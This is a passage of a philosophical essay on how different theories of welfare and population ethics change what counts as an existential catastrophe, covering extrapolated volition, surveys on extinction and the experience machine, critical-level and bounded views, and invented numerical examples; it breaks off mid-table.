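- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is today.

Yudkowsky would have the machine act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If 60 people each care with a strength of 1 and 10 others each care with a strength of 10, the totals are 60 and 100. He would also require much less agreement for a warning than for an instruction. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't begin to understand, that would be a fairly good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason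 to fill our lives with cheesecake.

The main argument for this approach is also an argument against naming a theory of welfare. Yudkowsky thinks human psychology contains hundreds of drives. If somebody gave a powerful machine a list of ten moral principles, people would lose whatever the list left out, as in stories where robots keep everyone safe but take away their liberty. Starting from whole human minds includes the drives that nobody thought to write down. The procedure is also supposed to detect in advance whether people would later be horrified by the outcome, and change course if so.

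But the procedure itself involves value judgements. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become a person who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated wish doesn't include the murder, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. That seems right, but it ranks Fred's wish to be a better person above his wish to kill. A fanatic might equally wish to be rid of his pity, and extrapolating his wishes in the same way would produce a more consistent fanatic.

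We also need to say which influences count as reflection. Arbital's account is meant to include valid arguments and exclude things that merely change people's minds, such as a rotating pattern that somehow hacks the brain. We could let people's own reflective judgement decide which influences count, but we would need a rough idea of reflection to begin with. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different reasonable starting points might all lead to the same final answer, or to different ones that each look correct by their own standards. He wanted the machine to stop safely if people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate. That is sensible for a machine, but someone using these wishes to define existential catastrophe would then have no value to assign to the future, and so no way to say how much an event destroyed.

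### Whether reflection would bring people together

Yudkowsky has also argued that a future shaped by slightly wrong values could be worth almost nothing. The essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives three examples of such futures, each shaped by minds that have nearly all of our values but lack one. A mind that lacked our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. One that wanted the feeling of discovery or love, but didn't care whether the feeling was accurate, would turn itself into an experience machine. A third might make real discoveries with no consciousness to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible.

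He rejects the idea that minds with alien values might build something wonderful in their own way. He would be happy with a future too strange for him to understand, as long as its strangeness grew out of human values. Otherwise he expects it to be pointless, like a universe full of paperclips. He points out that even the wish to welcome alien minds is a human value, which most possible minds wouldn't share.

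The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, asks what this implies about other humans. Some of his friends would happily repeat the best experience forever or live in experience machines. If they would still want this after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal future is about as bad as paperclips. Sharing a broad moral outlook wouldn't be enough to prevent such differences. Classical utilitarians have much in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, but the first group's ideal is a universe full of bliss and the second's is an empty one. Classical utilitarians might even disagree about which kind of bliss is best.

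The claim that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough is, in Carlsmith's words, a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". People share genes, brains and much of their upbringing, but nobody has shown that this is enough to make them agree. Yudkowsky himself thinks that facts correct our mistaken beliefs but nothing similar corrects our ultimate aims, so a mind working out its aims could settle on many different answers. He says this about AI systems, and Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't also apply to people.

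A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that after reflection humanity divides into ten groups, each equally likely to end up in control of the future. Each group values its own ideal future at 100 and extinction at 0. If value is fragile, each might value every other group's ideal at only 5. For a member of any group, the expected value of the future is then

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5.

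Suppose there are ten groups, each with a 10% chance that its ideals will prevail, and each values its own ideals at 100 and the others' at 5. The expected value for each group is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. If another group permanently takes control, that falls to 5, a loss of about 66%. If each group instead values the others' ideals at 80, the expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 80 = 82, and the same takeover destroys only about 2% of it. If losing 50% of expected value counts as an existential catastrophe, members of the other nine groups could call the takeover one in the first case, but nobody would have much reason to in the second.

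Carlsmith doesn't claim that we live in the first case. He thinks many people would create something far better than paperclips, and he cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific kinds of small difference. Removing boredom or consciousness altogether is a large change. Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that somebody will push the whole universe as hard as possible towards one goal, but people might compromise or leave each other alone instead. So it is reasonable to hope that human ideals are not so far apart. But this is only a hope, and anyone who says that an event would destroy most of what *we* would care about after reflection is relying on it.

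### What people say about extinction

We can't observe ideal reflection, but psychologists have asked people what they care about now. Their experiments also give some hints about reflection, because researchers can draw people's attention to something and see whether the answers change.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's claim about how most people compare peace, near-extinction and extinction. They divided 1,251 British participants into five groups and asked one group of 257 to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these in the expected order then said which difference in badness was greater. Those who chose the difference between 80% and 100% dying thought extinction uniquely bad. The other four groups answered altered versions of the question, and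 the researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

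These answers translate into fractions of value lost. If the future is worth 100 with no catastrophe and 0 with extinction, someone who thinks the first difference is greater must put the 80% catastrophe below 50, which means it destroys more than half the value that extinction would. With a 50% threshold, about 77% of the British participants who answered the plain question should call it an existential catastrophe, even if humanity could recover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord surely didn't intend that, which is a good reason not to read their phrase as referring to whatever people say when first asked.

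The reminder is more interesting as evidence about reflection. Telling participants only that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, which most presumably knew, doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were also more likely to hold this view. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree if they reflected more. They might, but the reminder directed attention to one consideration, and a vivid description of the deaths might have moved people the other way. Even with the reminder, the British participants split almost evenly.

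The version describing a wonderful future has to be interpreted differently because it changed the facts of the case as well as what people were thinking about. The responses to it indicate that many people care about how good the future would be, and any definition based on expected value also assumes that this matters. Among 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% thought extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. They may have reflected more than the general public, or they may have joined the cause because they already held this view.

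More recent surveys confirm that most people think extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports studies from 2022 to 2024. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years. Between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons the American participants found strongest included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first two suggest that people care about more than welfare, although progress might matter to them because it improves lives.

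It is harder to tell how much people care. In one sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When a different sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a separate study of 568 Americans, the researchers gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with examples of unlikely disasters worth preventing because so much was at stake. Most participants learned the method, but the trained group gave extinction no higher priority than the others did. Coleman and colleagues think such priorities may be fairly fixed, or that people may not have known how to apply what they had learned. A short lesson is much less than ideal reflection, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who understood expected value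 would adopt the priorities of those who use it.

### What people say about the experience machine

Surveys about Nozick's experience machine have influenced theories of welfare more directly. The philosopher Dan Weijers gave 79 students a version close to the original, and 84% declined to plug in. If they declined because they value reality for its own sake, that counts against the claim that only experiences matter to people.

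De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, offered another explanation for why people refuse to plug into an experience machine. He told students to imagine learning that they were already in one and asked whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose to leave when they knew nothing about their real lives, 13% when they would be in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. He concluded that people mostly prefer to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real, so their refusal to plug in is no evidence that they value reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) restates the case and adds that people may also refuse because they dislike risk.

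He tested each version on only 24 students, and the new version has its own bias, since staying put now means staying in the machine. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all of his best experiences in the machine. About 55% of the 82 participants said the machine would be the best choice for Boris himself.

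Rowland (2017) pointed out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that someone can value reality and still think Boris should give it up for a much more enjoyable life. Rowland therefore made Boris's two possible lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 participants (90%) chose reality. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good, so this looks like strong evidence that most people are not hedonists.

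Rowland's questionnaire didn't let participants say that the choice made no difference, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a severe flaw. Rowland replies that participants also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A better objection is that participants in this version give up nothing by choosing reality, so even someone who is 99% sure of hedonism has a reason to choose it, in case hedonism is false. The result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not that they give it much.

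Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, found that relationships matter too. When he offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine, 42% said accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines, and 68% said they should accept. Asking individuals whether to plug in is therefore a poor way to find out what people think of a future in which everyone has plugged in. None of these surveys measured what people think of that future as a whole, which one would need to know to say whether it was an existential catastrophe.

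Many participants also had trouble accepting the details of the story. The encyclopedia cites a study by Guido Löhr in which 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39% of the non-philosophers who did, seemed to have ignored or exaggerated some part of it, so training in philosophy apparently does little to prevent this. Some worried about leaving their families, for example, though Nozick had said to set that aside.

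Even if better surveys established that nearly everyone values reality for its own sake, hedonism could still be true, since most people could be wrong. At most, the best explanation for so many people caring about reality might be that it really is valuable. Rival explanations, such as a bias towards the life one already has, weaken that inference. A philosopher who thinks that value depends on our attitudes can make more use of the data, but only if people would keep those attitudes after learning about the bias.

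### What people say about happiness and suffering

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how people judge populations. Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They also thought that a world needs more happy people than unhappy people to be good overall, which suggests that they give suffering more weight than happiness.

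Some of the other answers were strange. Participants cared about average as well as total happiness, which led them to prefer adding suffering people to an already miserable world if doing so raised the average. For example, if ten people have a welfare of −10 each and an eleventh is added at −8, the average rises from −10 to about −9.8, but the total falls from −100 to −108. When prompted to reflect, participants more strongly preferred the better total. Few people would want to define the value of the future by the answers participants gave before reflecting.

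The extra weight on suffering may also come partly from how the question is framed. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, suggests asking what share of unhappy people would make a world bad overall. If people required 60% to be happy before calling a world good, and 60% to be unhappy before calling it bad, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike, with a neutral range in between. But someone who asked them only about good worlds would conclude that they gave suffering more weight. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, also thinks such framing effects are hard to avoid.

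These details matter if someone uses the survey to calculate what the world is worth. The essay *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the extra weight on suffering to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and finds the world's total welfare to be negative. Apart from the doubts about the question, this calculation assumes that the majority's weighting is correct, which no survey can establish. If the total were negative and stayed that way, extinction would destroy no value as far as welfare is concerned. Yet about two-thirds of the people in Coleman and colleagues' surveys said extinction would be bad. Perhaps they expect the future to be better than the present, or care about things other than welfare, or have never had to reconcile their opinions.

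## From the welfare of individuals to the value of the whole future

Even if everyone accepted the same theory of welfare and could measure welfare perfectly, they still couldn't say how much value a catastrophe would destroy. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley compares one person at welfare 5 with three people at welfare 2. The three people have more total welfare (6 versus 5), but the one person has higher average welfare (5 versus 2). Knowing more about how well these lives go wouldn't tell us whether to use the total or the average.

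That choice belongs to population axiology, which concerns how to add up the value of lives, whether it matters that some lives never begin, and how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Greaves says it is controversial whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all, partly because people disagree about these questions.

An example shows how much the answers differ. Suppose the future would contain 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom's lowest estimate, each at welfare 5, where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. Suppose also that each of the 8 billion people alive now would lose 5 units of welfare by dying in an extinction, a total loss of 4 × 10¹⁰.

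### The total view

The total view adds up everyone's lifetime welfare. The future lives are worth 10¹⁶ × 5 = 5 × 10¹⁶, so extinction is an immense loss. The main argument for the view is that a life worth living is a good thing, and more of a good thing is better. It is also hard to see why a happy life should be worth less because many other people are happy already.

The main difficulty is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of wonderful lives, the total view implies that some larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit pictured such people as never suffering but having only muzak and potatoes. Suppose an event permanently lowered everyone's welfare from 5 to 0.1 but allowed 10¹⁸ people to live instead of 10¹⁶. Total welfare would rise from 5 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Most people would call this event a disaster, but on the total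 view it doubles the value of the future.

Defenders of the total view can reply that every rival has some implication about as bad. Greaves's *Population axiology* describes a series of impossibility theorems, each proving that no theory can satisfy all the principles on some list of very plausible ones. Every list includes avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, or a close relative of it, and the total view satisfies all the other principles. Anyone who can accept the conclusion can therefore keep the rest of every list. Some philosophers also think our horror at the conclusion comes from biases and is poor evidence against it.

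### Critical levels

A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up. If the critical level is 6, the future in the example is worth

10¹⁶ × (5 − 6) = −10¹⁶.

The lives are as good for the people living them as before, but extinction is now a gain instead of a loss. The deaths of people already alive still count as a loss, because the subtraction applies to their lives whether or not they die early. But that loss of 4 × 10¹⁰ is tiny beside the gain of 10¹⁶. With a critical level of 4, the same future would be worth +10¹⁶. Whether the future's value is positive or negative therefore depends on a small difference between two numbers that nobody knows how to measure.

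People accept such a view mainly because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Lives at 0.1 fall below the critical level, so adding more of them makes things worse. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the view also favours long lives. One life at 10 contributes 10 − 6 = 4, while two shorter lives at 5 contribute 2 × (5 − 6) = −2.

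A critical level leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding tormented people can be better than adding people who are glad to be alive. With the level at 6, a hundred trillion people at −50 contribute 10¹⁴ × (−56) = −5.6 × 10¹⁵, which is less bad than the −10¹⁶ from 10¹⁶ people at 5. Lowering the critical level reduces this problem, but the view then again favours huge populations of lives that are only slightly good.

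Thornley thinks no critical level can avoid this problem. Two lives could differ by only one gumdrop's worth of pleasure and one hangnail's worth of pain, with the critical level between them. Enough lives of the better kind would be better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the slightly worse kind would be worse than any population of awful ones.

Some philosophers use a range of critical levels instead, and call one population at least as good as another only if it does at least as well at every level in the range. With a range from 0 to 6, the future in the example is worth +5 × 10¹⁶ at the lowest level and −10¹⁶ at the highest, so survival is neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Someone who holds this view can't calculate what fraction of the future's value an event destroys.

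### Lives that never begin

The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the starting point of person-affecting views by saying that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, explains the appeal of this thought in terms of complaints. If we create someone who has a bad life, that person has a complaint against us, but if we don't create someone who would have had a good life, nobody exists to complain.

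The simplest version counts only people alive now. The loss from extinction is then 4 × 10¹⁰, roughly one life for every million lost on the total view. The gap is so wide that, as Thomas notes, a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁶ extra lives might be worth as much in total welfare as the welfare of everyone alive.

This version is too simple to be right. Suppose a policy affects only people who haven't been born yet, and will give them all either blissful or hellish lives. Greaves observes that if only present people count, the two outcomes are equally good.

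A more plausible version is the Asymmetry, on which bad lives make the world worse but good lives don't make it better. It seems to favour extinction, since any long future will include some miserable people and the happy ones can't make up for them. Mogensen denies that this follows, because the argument assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Compare three worlds:

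| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World 3 seems better than World 2, because Carla gains more than Ben loses. If adding good lives is neutral, World 1 isn't better than World 2. World 1 therefore can't be better than World 3, because then it would also be better than World 2. So adding Ben's bad life together with Carla's good one doesn't make things worse.

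The same kind of reasoning also shows that adding good lives can cancel out an improvement. If Anna's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and Ben comes into existence with a welfare of 1, the result need not be better than Anna alone at 5. Someone who holds the Asymmetry will therefore find it hard to argue that survival is *better* than extinction, even by appealing to other values such as art or knowledge.

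The Asymmetry causes a deeper problem for definitions based on expected value. Thomas sketches a theory for comparing two options. It counts the welfare of people who exist in both, compares equal numbers of the people who exist in only one, and counts any surplus people only if their lives are bad. Now suppose a regime leaves the living unharmed but replaces 10¹⁶ future people at welfare 5 with 10¹⁶ different people at welfare 1. Compared with the good future, the loss is 4 × 10¹⁶ under the regime and only 4 × 10¹⁰ under extinction, so the regime looks a million times worse. But if we compare the regime directly with extinction, the regime is better, because the living survive and the surplus lives, which are slightly good, don't count against it.

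If we assign each future a single number, the numbers can't match all three comparisons, because a regime that is better than extinction can't also be further below the good future than extinction is. Thomas raises a related problem. The Asymmetry strongly suggests that we might be required to choose A over B, and B over C, but not A over C. Ordinary expected utility theory rules out such patterns, so it doesn't apply straightforwardly to the Asymmetry. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry can still care greatly about the far future, especially about preventing bad lives, but can't divide one loss of expected value by another.

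### Suffering against happiness

Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. Karl Popper suggested the idea when he wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", though he later rejected that reading. R. N. Smart's objection, now standard, is that the view implies that someone with a weapon able to kill everyone painlessly ought to use it. Few philosophers now hold the view, but Mogensen finds something compelling in its underlying thought that suffering demands a response in a way that the mere absence of pleasure does not.

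Milder views give suffering extra weight. Suppose each life at welfare 5 contains 8 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. If suffering counts double, each life contributes 8 − 6 = 2, and the future is worth 2 × 10¹⁶. If it counts triple, each life contributes 8 − 9 = −1, and the future is worth −10¹⁶, the same as with a critical level of 6. Prioritarians, who give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, are also somewhat more pessimistic than supporters of the total view, because they consider a life at −5 worse than a life at 5 is good.

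*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) examines an argument for a much stronger claim, that one sufficiently terrible life outweighs any number of good ones. The first main premise is that some number of tortured lives, say a million, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that enough of those slightly bad lives can outweigh any population of good lives.

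The first premise implies that even a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, a thousand slightly bad lives, then a million tortured lives would be no worse than a billion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the premise. But enough slightly bad lives outweigh all the good ones, and one tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives. So no amount of good can make up for it. (The argument also assumes that we can rank all populations consistently, and that the ranking of two populations doesn't depend on people whom the choice leaves unaffected.)

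The most serious problem with this conclusion is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since a long future will almost certainly contain at least one such life. Mogensen replies that the threshold might be so extreme that we can't be sure anyone will reach it. A theory about which populations are better also doesn't determine what we ought to do. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* adds that people can reasonably deny that extinction is bad, especially if it came about because everyone chose not to have children.

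The easiest way to reject the conclusion may be to give up the second premise. Some lives might be so good that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. On this view, a future with a great deal of severe suffering could still be worse than nothing.

### Whether value has a ceiling

On the total view, each additional life at welfare 5 adds as much as the one before, and value is unbounded. On a bounded view, additional good lives add less and less as value approaches a ceiling. As an illustration, let the value of *n* such lives be

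100 × *n* / (*n* + 10¹⁵).

Suppose a catastrophe permanently reduces the number of future lives from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁶ without making any of them worse. On the unbounded view, the catastrophe destroys 90% of the future's value. On the bounded view, value falls from about 99 to about 91, a loss of 8%. People who disagree only about the ceiling could therefore disagree about whether this was an existential catastrophe.

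A ceiling on value is attractive because it avoids some reckless gambles. Forethought imagines a choice between a guaranteed utopia and a gamble. In the utopia, a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely around our sun. The gamble offers a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal civilisation spread over some 20 billion galaxies, with extinction otherwise. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, the gamble is vastly better.

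Mogensen gives a more technical reason. Imagine tossing a coin until it lands tails, with a prize of 2 happy lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the sum is infinite. The gamble then looks better than any prize it could yield. Natural extensions of the usual axioms of rational choice rule this out by requiring bounded utility.

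It is hard to say what the ceiling should apply to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so each additional human life would add about as much value as the last. Similarly, Tarsney and Thomas prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that average welfare and several other non-additive measures come to agree with additive ones when the population our choices can't affect is large enough.

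If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, it can affect our choices, but Forethought finds other problems with this view. It can imply that one option is better than another even though the second has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total goodness, and a better chance of reaching some. Anyone who holds the view must also decide whether good and bad things share one curve or have separate ones.

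With separate curves for good and bad, a small amount of bad can remove much of the value of an enormous amount of good. Suppose a happy civilisation around one star gets more than halfway to the ceiling, and bad things count symmetrically. If people settle 10²² stars and only one is full of misery, that star removes more than half of the achievable value. With one shared curve, the good and bad cancel before the curve is applied. A million galaxies of misery, balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, would then be worth nothing, and adding one utopia around a single star would make the whole a mostly great future, which also seems wrong.

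A floor is even harder to defend. Near the floor, vast extra suffering makes hardly any difference, so someone with separate curves might have to accept it in exchange for a little good. With a shared curve, someone in a terrible world might have to accept a coin toss between multiplying its misery without limit and producing just enough happiness to balance the existing misery. With a ceiling but no floor, good things can add only so much value while bad things can subtract any amount, so a large enough future could have negative value even if misery was very rare in it.

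### Whose welfare counts

The example so far has counted only human beings. Mogensen asks about human survival but counts the welfare of every being that matters morally, which on a common view means every being that can feel. Philosophers disagree about whether a mouse's pain matters as much as an equally intense human pain, but animals might change the result even if their welfare is heavily discounted. Suppose each of the 10¹⁶ human lives involves raising 100 farm animals whose lives are slightly bad, at −0.1 each. The animals then contribute −10 for every human life at 5, so the future's total becomes −5 × 10¹⁶.

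People disagree about whether farm animals' lives are that bad. American farms raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007. Some writers say these chickens have the most wretched lives of any farm animal, while the economists Norwood and Lusk judge their lives short and dull but worth living.

Wild animals raise the opposite possibility, because humans displace them. If their lives are slightly good, the total view may prefer a planet with enormous numbers of them to one with far fewer but happier humans, which makes the Repugnant Conclusion a practical question. Displacing them is a benefit if their lives are bad, or if their lives are slightly good but fall below a high critical level. The effect could reverse over a longer period, since perhaps only a technological civilisation could protect animals from the brightening sun a billion years from now.

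Human extinction also wouldn't end animal suffering. Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism assumes a weapon that kills humans, but animals would still face hunger, disease and predators. Someone who wanted only to minimise suffering would have to ask whether people are likely to reduce it or spread it.

Digital minds could matter more than either, because people could copy them cheaply. The economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by copies of scanned human brains, many of which would exist for only minutes or hours to do a single task. Suppose a thousand of these copies each have a lifetime welfare of 0.01. On the total view, they add 10. With a critical level of 6, they add 1,000 × (0.01 − 6) = −5,990. If they have no experiences and only experience matters, they add nothing. Mogensen thinks it is easy to get lost in "conceptual fog" when reasoning about unfamiliar minds, and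 concentrates on animals instead.

### A future worth less than nothing

Perhaps nobody can tell whether the future will be good. In *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), Nicholas Kruus points out that people who estimate how bad extinction would be usually assume that lives will be good on average for up to billions of years. Experts' political and economic forecasts do little better than chance beyond about five years. History also depends on discoveries, and as Popper argued, nobody can predict a discovery without already having made it. Kruus considers the case in which we know nothing about the distant future. A good future would then be as likely as an equally bad one, so the distant future's expected value would be zero, and preventing extinction would be worth roughly as much as saving the people whom extinction would kill.

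The conclusion holds only if the ignorance is complete. Suppose the future will be worth either +5 × 10¹⁶ or −5 × 10¹⁶, and the evidence favours the good outcome by 50.1% to 49.9%. The expected value is then 0.002 × 5 × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁴, still 2,500 times what the living stand to lose. People usually try to make their lives better, which may justify a difference this small. But an equally small difference the other way would make the expected value −10¹⁴ and extinction look good, so weak evidence about the far future can determine the result.

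If the expected value of the future is negative, the usual test for an existential catastrophe misclassifies events. Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it reduces expected value by more than, say, 0.9 times the fall that extinction would cause. With a critical level of 6, and leaving aside the people now alive, extinction raises expected value from −10¹⁶ to 0, which is a "fall" of −10¹⁶. Any event that causes a fall greater than −0.9 × 10¹⁶ then passes the test. An event that changes nothing causes a fall of 0, so it would count as an existential catastrophe.

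Greaves acknowledges that her definitions pick out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself enormously bad. People who deny this may still want to call a permanent totalitarian takeover an existential catastrophe, and they would need a different benchmark. If what humans do to animals makes them doubt that extinction is bad, she suggests, they could use the value of human lives alone. In the farming example, that would restore a benchmark of 5 × 10¹⁶. It wouldn't help someone with a critical level of 6, because at that level the human lives make the total negative.

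## How each theory of welfare changes the expected value lost

Even people who add up the value of future lives, and expect the total to be positive, need a theory of welfare to say how much of that value an event would destroy. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives includes only people living on Earth. On that estimate, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁸ lives. He also gives two far larger estimates, 10³⁴ years of biological human life in the accessible universe and 10⁵⁴ years if most future minds run on computers.

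Newberry points out in *How many lives does the future hold* that figures like these concern how many people could exist, rather than how many will exist in expectation. To turn one into an expected value, we have to multiply it by the probability of such a future and by the value of a year of life in it. Bostrom mostly assumes the value of a year of life, and his assumption differs for each estimate.

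Bostrom's figure for Earth depends only on future human lives being good on the whole, which people can accept under any of the three theories. Good lives are already common, and he expects later ones to be better.

For the second estimate, he assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. That gives an average of 10⁹ × 10⁹ / 10³ = 10¹⁵ years of life per star. He also has to assume that a life near a distant star is worth as much as one on Earth, but a theory of welfare gives no obvious reason to deny that.

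The 10⁵⁴ figure is for emulations, which are computer simulations of human brains. Bostrom estimates that a star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, that a brain needs 10¹⁷, and that stars last five billion years on average. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds at a time and support

10²⁵ × 5 × 10⁹ = 5 × 10³⁴ years of life,

which is more than his second estimate allows for all the habitable planets within reach. But the years count only if emulations have welfare. If they have as much as we do, an event that permanently ruled out emulations, and left biological humans free to settle space, would destroy all but about one part in 10²⁰ of the possible value. If emulations have no welfare, the same event would destroy nothing.

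Bostrom allows for doubt by giving the largest estimate only a 1% chance of being right. In lives of ordinary length it comes to 10⁵², so cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom writes "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion.)

### Greaves's test in symbols

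In symbols, Greaves counts an event C as an existential catastrophe if

EV − EV(C) > α × [EV − EV(X)].

EV is the expected value of the future on present evidence, EV(C) is what it would be if C happened, and EV(X) is what it would be after immediate, painless extinction. To find EV(C), Greaves moves the probability of every possible world without C to the worlds that would be likely to result if C happened, changing only what C would cause. She doesn't set an exact threshold α, but suggests 90% or perhaps 50%, because the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague.

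Both sides of the inequality are differences, so it doesn't matter where anyone puts the zero of their scale. If extinction is worth 0 and a flourishing future 100, adding 50 to both leaves the gap at 100. The size of the unit doesn't matter either, because doubling every value doubles both sides. A hedonist can therefore count in hours of bliss and an objective list theorist in some quite different unit, and we can still compare the fractions they arrive at. (Averaging their values would be another matter, since that requires a common unit.)

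### Four invented futures

The following example and its numbers are invented. There are four possible futures. In the first, people live rich lives, with love, discovery and a fair amount of frustration. In the second, machines feel bliss and do little else. In the third, beings want many things very strongly and get all of them, but feel almost no joy. The fourth is extinction. The probabilities of these futures then change when the world's governments irrevocably give most of the reachable stars to a movement that wants to fill them with bliss machines.

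| | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich human lives | 10 | 60 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Bliss machines | 100 | 30 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Satisfied, nearly joyless beings | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The values already include whatever rule each theorist uses to add up lives. The desire theorist gives the bliss machines 30 because they want little, and gives the human future 60 because people want a great deal but don't get all of it. The objective list theorist gives the machines 5 for their pleasure, which is one of several goods on the list.

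Before the event, the expected values are

- hedonism: 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 25
- desire theory: 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 46
- objective list: 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 52

and afterwards they are

- hedonism: 0.05 × 10 + 0.65 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 65.5
- desire theory: 0.05 × 60 + 0.65 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 32.5
- objective list: 0.05 × 100 + 0.65 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.25

Extinction is worth 0 in every column, so it would destroy all of the earlier expected value. The event destroys 29% (13.5 / 46) of what extinction would destroy according to the desire theorist, and 82% (42.75 / 52) according to the objective list theorist. With α at 50%, only the objective list theorist calls the event an existential catastrophe, and with α at 90%, no theorist does.

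Under hedonism, the event is a gain of 40.5, well over the 25 that the whole future was worth before. By Greaves's standard, it is an existential eucatastrophe, one of the best things that has ever happened.

The event only moves a probability of 0.45 from rich human lives to bliss machines. The expected value lost is therefore 0.45 times the difference in value between those two futures, which is 0.45 × (100 − 5) = 42.75 for the objective list theorist and 0.45 × (10 − 100) = −40.5, a gain, for the hedonist. The chance of extinction stays at 20%, so tracking extinction risk alone would not reveal the change.

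The objective list theorist's loss stays below 90% mainly because the human future keeps a tenth of its original probability. If the event had ruled out that future, expected value would have fallen to 4.5, a loss of 91%. For someone who thought a universe of bliss machines was worse than extinction, and valued it at −10 instead of 5, the original event would reduce expected value from 49 to −0.5, a loss of 101%.

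Two more events help show when the theories disagree. The first is a pandemic that raises the chance of extinction from 20% to 68% and lowers the chances of the other three futures proportionally, to 20%, 8% and 4%. The second is a permanent worldwide ban on designed beings, which moves all the probability of the bliss machines and the joyless beings to rich human lives.

| Event | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
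|---|---|---|---|
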